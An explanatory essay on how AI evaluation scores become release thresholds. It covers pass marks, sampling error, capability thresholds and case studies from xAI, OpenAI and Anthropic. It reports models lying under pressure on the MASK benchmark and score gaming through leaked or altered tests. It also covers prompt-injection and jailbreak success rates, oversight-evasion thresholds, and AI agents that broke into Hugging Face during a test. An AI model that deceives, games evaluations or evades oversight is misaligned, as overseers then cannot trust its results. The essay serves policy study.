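# Translating AI evaluation results into pass-or-fail approval thresholds

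## From a test score to an approval decision

An evaluation of an AI model is one or more tests of what the model can do or tends to do. An approval decision determines whether anyone may release the model. Whoever makes that decision has to turn a result such as "completed 60 per cent of the tasks" into a pass or a fail. The cutoff is the value at which the verdict changes from pass to fail, whatever quantity they use. Choosing a cutoff for AI models is hard, partly because scores are only loosely related to harm and partly because people haven't agreed on how much harm to tolerate.

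### Approval regulation

In some industries, a company may not sell a product until an authority has judged the evidence about it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. Under their definition, the regulator requires the firm to test the product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many rules require testing but don't let the regulator block the product. For instance, a 2023 US executive order made developers report certain test results to the government but didn't tie them to any approval.

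Drugs are the usual example. The U.S. Code's section on *New drugs* bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the application. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models much as the US approves aircraft designs, recounts the disaster that led to the FDA's powers. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common strep medicine. It had passed the company laboratory's checks of flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress passed the first law requiring evidence of safety before sale.

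AI has no regime as settled as this. Leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their most capable models and what they do with the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's, which gives the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Governments have begun to take part. The EU's Code of Practice has developers determine whether each serious risk is acceptable. The US government reviews models under a nominally voluntary framework that it has reportedly declined to publish, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

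### What the tests measure

Evaluations come in four main kinds. The cheapest is the question set, often called a benchmark. Testers ask every model the same questions and count the right answers or, in a safety test, the harmful answers.

Task-based tests give the model tools and a goal, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice network, and check whether it reaches the goal. A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the details of the run matter. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers fix the model, the prompt and the tools, control the environment, repeat the run and keep a trace of what happened.

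In expert red-teaming, skilled people try to make the model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators run on banks. They think both have the same weakness, because testers mostly try scenarios they have already imagined. Banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring the harm itself. Researchers give some people the model and others only the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine, and set both groups a task that stands in for a harmful one. The difference in performance is the uplift. These studies need many qualified participants, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests with representative numbers of people remain uncommon. Uplift studies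 are also slow and expensive, and in areas that touch national security they can themselves be a security risk.

### The chain from score to verdict

None of these tests produces an approval decision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk". They follow the same order as established safety standards, which is to analyse the risk, compare it with criteria set beforehand, and then decide. The example of an invented model, Heron, shows how much a tester has to add during this process.

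Heron's developer tests it on 40 practice networks that imitate those of small companies. Heron takes full control of 24 of them, so its score is 60 per cent.

The next step is to claim that Heron is capable of breaking into an ordinary small company's network without expert help. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for inferring real-world behaviour from a test result. First, the sample must be large enough. With only 40 networks, a score of 60 per cent is compatible with a true success rate from about 45 to 74 per cent. Second, the test must resemble real use, and real companies may have better or worse defences than the practice ones. Third, the performance must carry over to cases outside the test, which it may not if Heron's training data included solutions to the practice networks.

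A further assumption concerns elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. If that happened here, 60 per cent is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what the model can do.

Many developers draw their line at this point in the chain, using a capability threshold, which describes an ability that triggers safeguards or a halt once a model has it. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum prefers such thresholds for now because capability is easier to measure than risk, but it concedes that capability alone may leave out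 how people would use the system.

The analyst has to estimate risk, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes in the usual way, as the likelihood of an event together with the severity of the harm. To do this, the analyst uses a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the ability could lead to harm. Suppose that criminals in Heron's home country already hold 1,000 small companies to ransom each year, at a cost of $100,000 each. Analysts judge that with unrestricted use of Heron, the criminals would attack 300 more, adding $30 million a year in losses. The analysts then account for safeguards, the measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do. Heron refuses requests that look criminal, and its developer monitors accounts and closes suspicious ones. If these safeguards stop four in five of the extra attacks, 60 remain, causing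 $6 million a year in losses.

Hardly any of this came from the tests on the 40 practice networks. The $6 million figure depends on how many criminals would switch to Heron and whether they could get the same help from a rival model. It also assumes that the safeguards will hold for as long as Heron is on the market, against people with more time and motive than the testers had. An analyst can gather evidence on each of these points, but an error in any of them directly changes the final figure.

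The regulator then compares the estimate with its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. A risk threshold expresses that tolerance as a limit on the probability and severity of harm. If the limit is $10 million a year in expected extra losses, Heron passes with its estimate of $6 million. A regulator that doubts the estimate might still consider $10 million the dangerous level but refuse any model above $5 million. The $5 million difference is a safety margin, and Heron fails when it is applied.

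The comparison also leaves the regulator some discretion. The regulator could clear Heron for vetted security firms only, or send it back for stronger safeguards and a new estimate. In the procedure that Ziosi and colleagues describe, developers repeat these last two steps until the risk is acceptable, or they halt the release.

### Why the last step is a choice

Two officials could accept every figure in Heron's file and still reach opposite verdicts because one would tolerate $10 million a year in extra losses and the other $2 million. Neither would have made an arithmetic mistake, and testing Heron on a forty-first network would not settle their disagreement.

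This is why a cutoff can't be a purely technical matter. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a workshop where experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power agreed that thresholds answer the question "how safe is safe enough?" and so involve value judgements. They added that expressing a threshold as a probability can obscure how much it depends on those judgements. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, break the judgement into three trade-offs, all of which apply to Heron. Someone has to weigh the benefit to companies that would use Heron to find holes in their own networks against the harm to companies that criminals would use it to attack. Someone also has to decide how much the developer should spend on safeguards, which will turn away some honest security workers as well. And if the true figure could be $2 million or $40 million,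 someone has to decide how much that uncertainty should count against release.

The trade-offs involve two possible mistakes: approving a model that is too dangerous (a wrong approval) and refusing one that is safe enough (a wrong refusal). With the same tests, a stricter cutoff produces fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. Opponents of approval rules stress the wrong refusals. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a leading model could "slow or stop progress across the entire economy". Supporters stress the catastrophes that wrong approvals could cause. The two officials would disagree even about which mistake they faced, because releasing Heron is a wrong approval by one standard and refusing it is a wrong refusal by the other.

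Testers also need to know the tolerance before they start, because it determines how long the test should be and what a good result would prove. Suppose a regulator will not accept a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 100. By Kaur's calculation, 299 test prompts without a harmful answer would be enough, because a model with that failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If the regulator will accept no more than one harmful answer in 100,000, the same calculation gives about 300,000 prompts, again without a harmful answer.

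### What a drug trial has that a model evaluation lacks

Drug regulators face the same chain and manage to reach verdicts. They have three things to hold on to.

Under US law, a drug is approved for a defined use. Approval depends on whether it has its claimed effect under the conditions on its label, so a heart drug doesn't have to be shown to treat migraine. Approval also relies on a measured outcome. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA prefers trials with a clinical endpoint, a precisely defined variable that reflects how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", such as survival time.

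Drug approval also relies on a conventional significance level, which caps the chance that a useless drug will look effective. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, write that of 10,000 inert substances, about 250 would pass a single trial by luck and about 6 would pass two. The FDA traditionally relied on two trials, but Prasad and Makary, writing as agency officials, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. They argue that laboratory science can provide much of the evidence that the second trial did. Critics may think that too lax, but they can at least dispute a known error rate. The dispute also shows that the convention was a choice rather than a fact about drugs. A drug that meets the threshold is still not guaranteed approval, because the FDA must also find that its benefits outweigh its risks.

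A general-purpose model has no label listing its approved uses, as a drug does. People will use it to write letters, and some will try to use it to write malware. Testers can't observe real-world harm during a test, so they measure an ability and infer the harm it could lead to. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators know roughly where to look for trouble and have good statistics on dangers such as liver damage, but that it is unclear whether anyone can list the harms from AI, let alone estimate their probabilities. Unlike a drug molecule, a model can also change after approval, because a developer or customer can retrain it or connect it to new tools. There is also no convention for what chance of a wrong approval is acceptable.

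Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not be in place yet, but they don't call it impossible. Some participants in the OECD workshop were more hopeful, and pointed out that nuclear power was also a new industry when people first discussed thresholds for it.

In the meantime, regulators and developers have five ways of drawing the line:

1. They can set a pass mark, which is a score or failure rate on a named test, and refuse any model that misses it.
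2. They can describe a dangerous capability and require safeguards or a halt once a model has it.
3. They can start from a tolerable level of risk and work backwards to the test result that corresponds to it.
4. They can estimate what a wrong approval and a wrong refusal would each cost, and put the cutoff where the expected cost is lowest.
5. They can do without a fixed line and have the developer submit a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, for a regulator to judge.

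## Fixed pass marks on named tests

The most direct way to set a threshold is to name a test and a pass mark, and to bar the release of any model that fails. Heron, the invented model that broke into 24 of 40 practice networks, would fail if the regulator had announced beforehand that no model may break into more than half of them. Nobody would have to estimate how many criminals would switch to Heron or how long its safeguards would hold.

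Anyone with the test and access to the model can check the verdict by rerunning the test. Every developer faces the same pass mark, and one that misses it has little to dispute because the regulator set the mark before the result came in. A count of 24 out of 40 also involves few assumptions that a company can dispute, unlike a risk estimate, which contains dozens.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI (2025), the company that makes the Grok models, put two pass marks in the Risk Management Framework it published in August 2025. The first concerned biological and chemical weapons. With SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, xAI had built an internal set of harmless and restricted queries about biology and chemistry. To be fit for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

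The second was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be advantageous and records its answer. The tester then asks for the model's belief in a separate, neutral setting and compares the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. An answer can't count as a lie if the model has no consistent belief about the question, so inconsistent beliefs also lower the rate.

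xAI gave no reason for either figure where it set them. It described the events it most wanted to prevent as those causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it didn't show how an answer rate of 1 in 20 would keep the risk of such an event low. The first criterion also ignored the harmless queries in the set, so a model that refused everything would have passed.

Within a week, an xAI model failed the second pass mark. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for the model, which was built to write software. xAI released it anyway, explaining that the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Yet the same card acknowledged that people could use it as a general chat model. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected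 that the criterion had no exception for coding models. The post also noted that xAI hadn't said whether the model met the 1-in-20 criterion, and called both limits so weak that meeting them was little evidence of safety.

The episode partly supports the case for pass marks, because an outsider needed only two published numbers to show that xAI had broken its own rule. But xAI wrote the rule, ran the test and decided whether to release, and nobody else had the power to stop the release.

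A model's score on a named test can depend on how the model is run. xAI's later *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when the model reasoned before answering and 63 per cent when it didn't. Customers could use either mode, and xAI's criterion didn't specify which one had to pass.

The first criterion had a similar gap. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter that screens users' requests missed 3 per cent of restricted biology queries. When the testers added prompt injection, which uses planted text to divert the system, it missed 20 per cent. The model may still refuse a query that gets past the filter, so its answer rates could be lower. If they matched the filter's miss rates, the model would pass without prompt injection and fail with it. xAI also disclosed that its earlier cards had mistakenly reported refusal results for English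 prompts only, although the test set covered six languages. A pass mark therefore has to specify the mode, prompts, languages and kinds of attack as well as the number.

Neither figure is in xAI's current framework. When xAI (2025) reissued the policy in December as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, it kept both and repeated a promise to add more. xAI (2026) then dropped them, without explaining why, from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. That version refers to acceptance criteria and a safety margin but gives no values for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published that August, xAI reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Since the published framework gives no values for those thresholds, outsiders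 can't check the claim as they could with Grok Code Fast 1.

### A pass mark in a national standard

China's rules for generative AI services include tests of this kind. They first appeared in SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The tests use banks of questions, with required pass and refusal rates. Providers carry out the assessment themselves and include it in the file they submit when they register a public service, but unlike at xAI, someone other than the developer can withhold permission.

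The successor is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The 2024 document set out assessment requirements, but the new standard puts "reference methods" for assessment in an annex marked informative, which means they are guidance and do not bind anyone who claims to comply, as a normative annex would. The "T" in GB/T also marks the whole standard as recommended. These distinctions may matter little to a company seeking registration, because an authority can insist on a recommended method before it accepts a filing.

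### Passing by luck

A test uses a sample of queries, and a sample can flatter a model. Suppose the rule is a failure rate below 5 per cent and the tester uses 100 queries, so that a model passes with four failures or fewer. A model with a true failure rate of 8 per cent ought to fail. The probability that it fails on exactly *k* of the 100 queries is

C(100, *k*) × 0.08^*k* × 0.92^(100 − *k*),

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* queries from 100. Adding up the results for *k* = 0 to 4 gives 0.09, so the model passes about one time in eleven. If the rule were "at most 5 per cent" instead of "below 5 per cent", a fifth failure would be allowed and the chance would double to 18 per cent.

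Good models can also miss the mark by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 3 per cent will do so, by failing on five or more queries, in 18 per cent of such tests.

Retries make wrong approvals more likely. If a developer may submit five versions of the 8 per cent model, each tested on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 38 per cent. A regulator that allows retries therefore has to count them or demand a better score each time.

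A stricter tester would ask for a result that a model at the limit would rarely produce. If the true failure rate is exactly 5 per cent, each response has a 0.95 chance of being safe, so the chance of 59 safe responses in a row is 0.95^59, or 0.048. With 58 queries it is 0.051. A run of 59 is therefore the shortest clean run that a model at the limit would achieve less than 5 per cent of the time, and a worse model would achieve it even less often. Testers therefore say that 59 trials without a failure support "below 5 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence. This means that the test would pass a model at or above the limit less than 5 per cent of the time, not that this particular model has a 95 per cent probability of being below it.

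For any limit *p*, the number of clean trials needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires 29,956 trials. Kaur's figures of 299 and 300,000 prompts come from the same formula. Halving a small limit roughly doubles the number of trials, which is a serious problem when a skilled person has to write each query or judge each answer.

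Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of the 5 per cent limit, has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. A longer test that allows some failures rejects fewer good models. The table compares four ways of testing for a failure rate below 5 per cent.

| Number of queries | Failures allowed | Chance that an 8% model passes | Chance that a 3% model fails |
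|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0.7% | 83% |
| 100 | 4 | 9% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 49 | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 38 | under 0.01% | 6% |

The last row uses the largest number of failures in 1,000 that still supports "below 5 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence. Models only just over the limit would pass nearly half the time under the row above. They pass less often under the last row, which also rejects more good models.

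xAI compared the observed rate directly with the limit and made no allowance for luck. Grok 4.1 scored 49 per cent on MASK in its reasoning mode, which met the criterion. With 1,000 questions, that score is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 46 to 52 per cent, and a model with a true rate of exactly 50 per cent would do as well or better about a quarter of the time.

All these calculations assume that the queries are a random sample of the ones that matter and that the results are independent of each other. A thousand rewordings of ten questions provide much less information than a thousand different questions. A safety margin also has to cover errors other than sampling error.

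### Training to the test

Once a score decides whether a product can go on sale, the developer has a reason to improve the score by whatever means is easiest, which need not involve cheating. xAI found that a short instruction to be truthful, added to the text that Grok 4 Fast receives before each conversation, cut its MASK dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 per cent without. The score doesn't show whether the instruction makes the model more honest everywhere or works mainly on questions like those in MASK, in which case the behaviour that concerned the regulator has not improved. xAI also did not include the instruction when it deployed the model, so a rule that let developers choose the text used in testing could pass a configuration that few customers would run.

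Improving one score can also worsen another. xAI suspected that its safety training was partly to blame for Grok Code Fast 1's result on MASK, because the training had taught the model to answer every query that wasn't clearly meant for something prohibited.

Leaked questions distort scores more directly. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and a public benchmark can easily end up in it, as has already happened with one OpenAI used to test models' ability to exploit software flaws. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 8 per cent, but half the test queries were in its training data and it has learned to refuse all of those. It will score about 4 per cent and pass a 5 per cent limit. Lengthening the test to 100,000 queries won't help if the same share has leaked, because the tester will only get a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

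A developer can also change the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent on a modified version of MASK, compared with 43 per cent for Grok 4. By August 2026 xAI was using "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9 per cent on that version. The correction is reasonable, since a model that plays a villain on request isn't deceiving anyone, but nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27 per cent came from the model and how much from the grading. The correction would also have made the old limit of 1 in 2 far easier to meet, even with the limit itself unchanged.

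Even an honest score on an unleaked test may have little to do with harm. A model that answers only 1 in 20 requests may still answer a determined person who keeps asking. If each differently worded attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 20 times gets at least one answer 64 per cent of the time. Whether this matters depends on what the answer contains and whether the person could have found it elsewhere, and an answer rate measures neither. It also gives the same weight to a trivial detail as to the missing step in making a weapon. A regulator who picks 5 per cent without evidence that test scores predict real harm has no particular reason to prefer it to 1 or 10.

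### Secret questions, fresh questions and several tests

Defenders of pass marks can answer the first of these problems by keeping the questions secret from the developer. xAI kept its restricted queries from the public but held them itself, so it could train on them and outsiders couldn't check its results. If a regulator or an independent laboratory held the questions, the developer couldn't prepare for individual ones. The tester would also need to run the model where the developer couldn't record the questions, or they would stay secret for only one test.

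The best argument for a pass mark is that anyone can check the verdict, but this is harder when the test questions are secret. A regulator can partly make up for this by publishing the grading rules and some examples in advance, and by releasing the old questions once it has replaced them.

Using new questions in each round limits the damage from leaks, but makes it harder to keep the test at the same difficulty. Suppose an older model fails on 4 per cent of last year's questions and 7 per cent of this year's. The new questions may be harder, or the model may have seen the old ones in training. To find out, the tester has to try both sets on a model that couldn't have seen either. If the new set is harder, keeping the pass mark at a 5 per cent failure rate makes the rule stricter than the regulator announced.

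The third reply is to require several tests. If a model has a 9 per cent chance of passing one test by luck, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing two, provided the results are independent. But more models will be wrongly refused. A model with a true failure rate of 3 per cent on each of five 100-query tests would pass all five only 37 per cent of the time, so each test has to be longer than if it were used alone.

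Using several tests helps most when they measure different things. xAI tested Grok 4.6 on several collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The model gave prohibited help in 0.04 per cent of cases on the company's standard collection, 1 per cent on long conversations and 3.9 per cent on a public set called StrongREJECT. Its predecessor, Grok 4.5, scored 0.73 per cent on the standard collection and 1.5 per cent on StrongREJECT. The newer model was therefore safer on the standard collection but less safe on StrongREJECT, and a rule with a 1 per cent limit would have passed it on the first test and failed it on the second.

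## Lines drawn at dangerous capabilities

To set a capability threshold, analysts first ask what a model would have to be able to do to contribute to a disaster. They then use test scores as evidence of whether a model has that ability. By contrast, a regulator who sets a pass mark starts by picking a score and hopes it is related to harm.

By early 2025, capability thresholds had become the most common kind in frontier safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, which argues for them mainly by comparing them with two alternatives. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so it can miss a small dangerous model and catch large harmless ones. A risk threshold measures what people care about. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, such as a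 maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of failures that engineers understand well. AI has no such record, and its failures may take forms nobody has seen. Capabilities are closer to harm than computation is, and testers can measure them now, so the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls capability thresholds a "compelling compromise".

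These thresholds also let testers look for an ability before anyone has used it to cause harm. A developer that has described the ability in advance has time to prepare safeguards that take months to build, and can't so easily invent a standard once a finished model is waiting for release. But the Forum acknowledged many open questions, including how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold.

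### How four developers word their thresholds

Developers largely agree on which risks to look for. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) names weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by models. But developers describe the dangerous capabilities differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if it is measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse,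 and a model at Critical creates an unprecedented one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, analysts identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and list the minimum abilities it would need to do so. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, analysts start with a catastrophic outcome, identify scenarios that could produce it, and assess whether the model would contribute substantially to any of them. Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability threshold with an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards that was stricter at higher levels.

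The table compares the thresholds that apply to biological weapons.

| Developer and level | Ability described | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new one without human intervention when connected to equipment | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
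| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, a safety case, and external release only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meta, general test | Would contribute substantially to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Development or release once Meta has put safeguards in place and validated them |
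| Anthropic, before 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons | The ASL-3 package of security and release safeguards |

These descriptions call for different evidence. Experts could give a model one of OpenAI's Critical tasks and see whether it succeeds. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "expected harm", which experts couldn't observe directly because it also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model. That threshold therefore requires part of the risk estimate that capability thresholds were supposed to avoid. All four developers also use words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially" where a pass mark would have a number.

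A measure of help also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising with each release. If developers compared each model only with the previous one, each release might add too little help to cross the threshold, however large the total became.

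None of the consequences in the last column is a permanent refusal. Even OpenAI's halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards. A capability threshold identifies the models that need stronger protection, but someone still has to decide whether that protection is good enough for release.

### Scores that inform a judgement

OpenAI says it starts with automated tests for dangerous abilities. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the ability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. The finding also reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", so no score determines it automatically.

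The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests that OpenAI used to judge whether Astra, its most capable model at the time, could help a novice enough to reach the High level for biology. For three of them, the indicative threshold was roughly the score an expert would need to beat 80 per cent of other experts. For the fourth, which tested tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by working in a laboratory, it was the score experts would get if they answered by consensus.

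| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra's raw scores exceeded two of the four thresholds. Its adjusted scores, in the last column, also exceeded a third, the one for the tacit knowledge test. OpenAI makes the adjustment because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still be able to answer them, and someone who bypassed the refusals could obtain those answers. OpenAI intends the adjusted score to be an upper bound.

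OpenAI treated Astra as High, but its reasons didn't amount to a rule such as "three out of four". It suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative, and it noted that laboratory studies might later change its mind.

The thresholds for the Critical level are less well supported. OpenAI introduced three new tests and kept one existing test, all of which ask the model to predict the results of biological experiments. There was no obvious human score to use as a threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that setting thresholds for the three new tests was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and a different group of experts might have led to different thresholds. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology.

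### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic faced a closer call in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4, over whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background obtain and use a biological weapon. Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.

Participants with no work experience with bioweapons had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one, and graders marked the plans against a detailed rubric. A control group used only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, about 2.5 times the control group's average.

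According to Anthropic's modelling, uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below that, so a developer that used 2.8 as a pass mark would have cleared the model.

Anthropic decided instead that the result was too close to rule out the dangerous ability, which it had ruled out for earlier models. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including tighter security against theft of the model and filters that screen conversations for help with such weapons, and released Claude Opus 4 with them on 22 May. Anthropic did not claim to have shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

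The trial's small size supports that caution. With a control average of 25 per cent, a multiple of 2.8 corresponds to an assisted average of 70 per cent. In a group of ten, one participant scoring 70 points higher would have raised the average from 63 to 70. The control average was just as uncertain. If the true averages were 22 per cent for the control group and 66 per cent for the assisted group, the multiple would be 3.

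Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, whose multiple on this trial was 1.7, under the lower safety level. It did not clear a model with a multiple of 2.5, although the stated figure was 2.8. Anthropic didn't publish a cutoff between 1.7 and 2.5, and may not have had one, since it also considered knowledge tests and expert red-teaming.

The "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. When it's unclear whether a model has a dangerous ability, the rule treats the model as if it does. OpenAI follows the same practice, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, presents it as an example of a safety margin. Google DeepMind has written the idea into one of its lower-tier thresholds. A model reaches that threshold when it is good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule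 out that it would significantly undermine human control.

The rule applies to more models as they improve, because many tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish it. A model that can't answer questions about failed experiments is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through laboratory work, but one that answers them all may or may not be able to. OpenAI says the same about some of its own tests. Once every new model does well on such tests, the developer has to build harder ones or treat every later model as dangerous.

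When crossing a threshold means adding safeguards, a developer can readily treat it as crossed if the evidence doesn't rule out the dangerous ability. If crossing it meant that the model could never be released, the developer would have a much stronger reason to argue that the evidence did rule the ability out.

### Astra reaches the highest level

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold to a model in August 2026. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

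On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to the announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model acted as an agent, including training and testing.

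Training also slowed, but only partly because of the threshold. Shortly before, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slower pace to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

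On 1 September, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The automated tests alone could not have settled this. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

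OpenAI's security experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to succeed against the official release. It also produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

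Results from outside OpenAI were more mixed. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

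A strict reader of the definition could have argued from these findings that Astra was not Critical. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's own experts reported on two. OpenAI did not specify what benchmark score would count as Critical or how many systems count as "many". It considered the evidence as a whole and chose the more cautious reading, which meant extra work and delay.

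OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the finding and 27 days after the first warning. Ordinary users did not get all the capabilities the experts had tested. On one set of tasks, which required showing that a flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with the standard safeguards and 92 per cent with the settings for vetted security workers. The capability finding applies to the underlying model, but the risk to the public depends largely on how well OpenAI can keep ordinary users from getting the vetted workers' settings.

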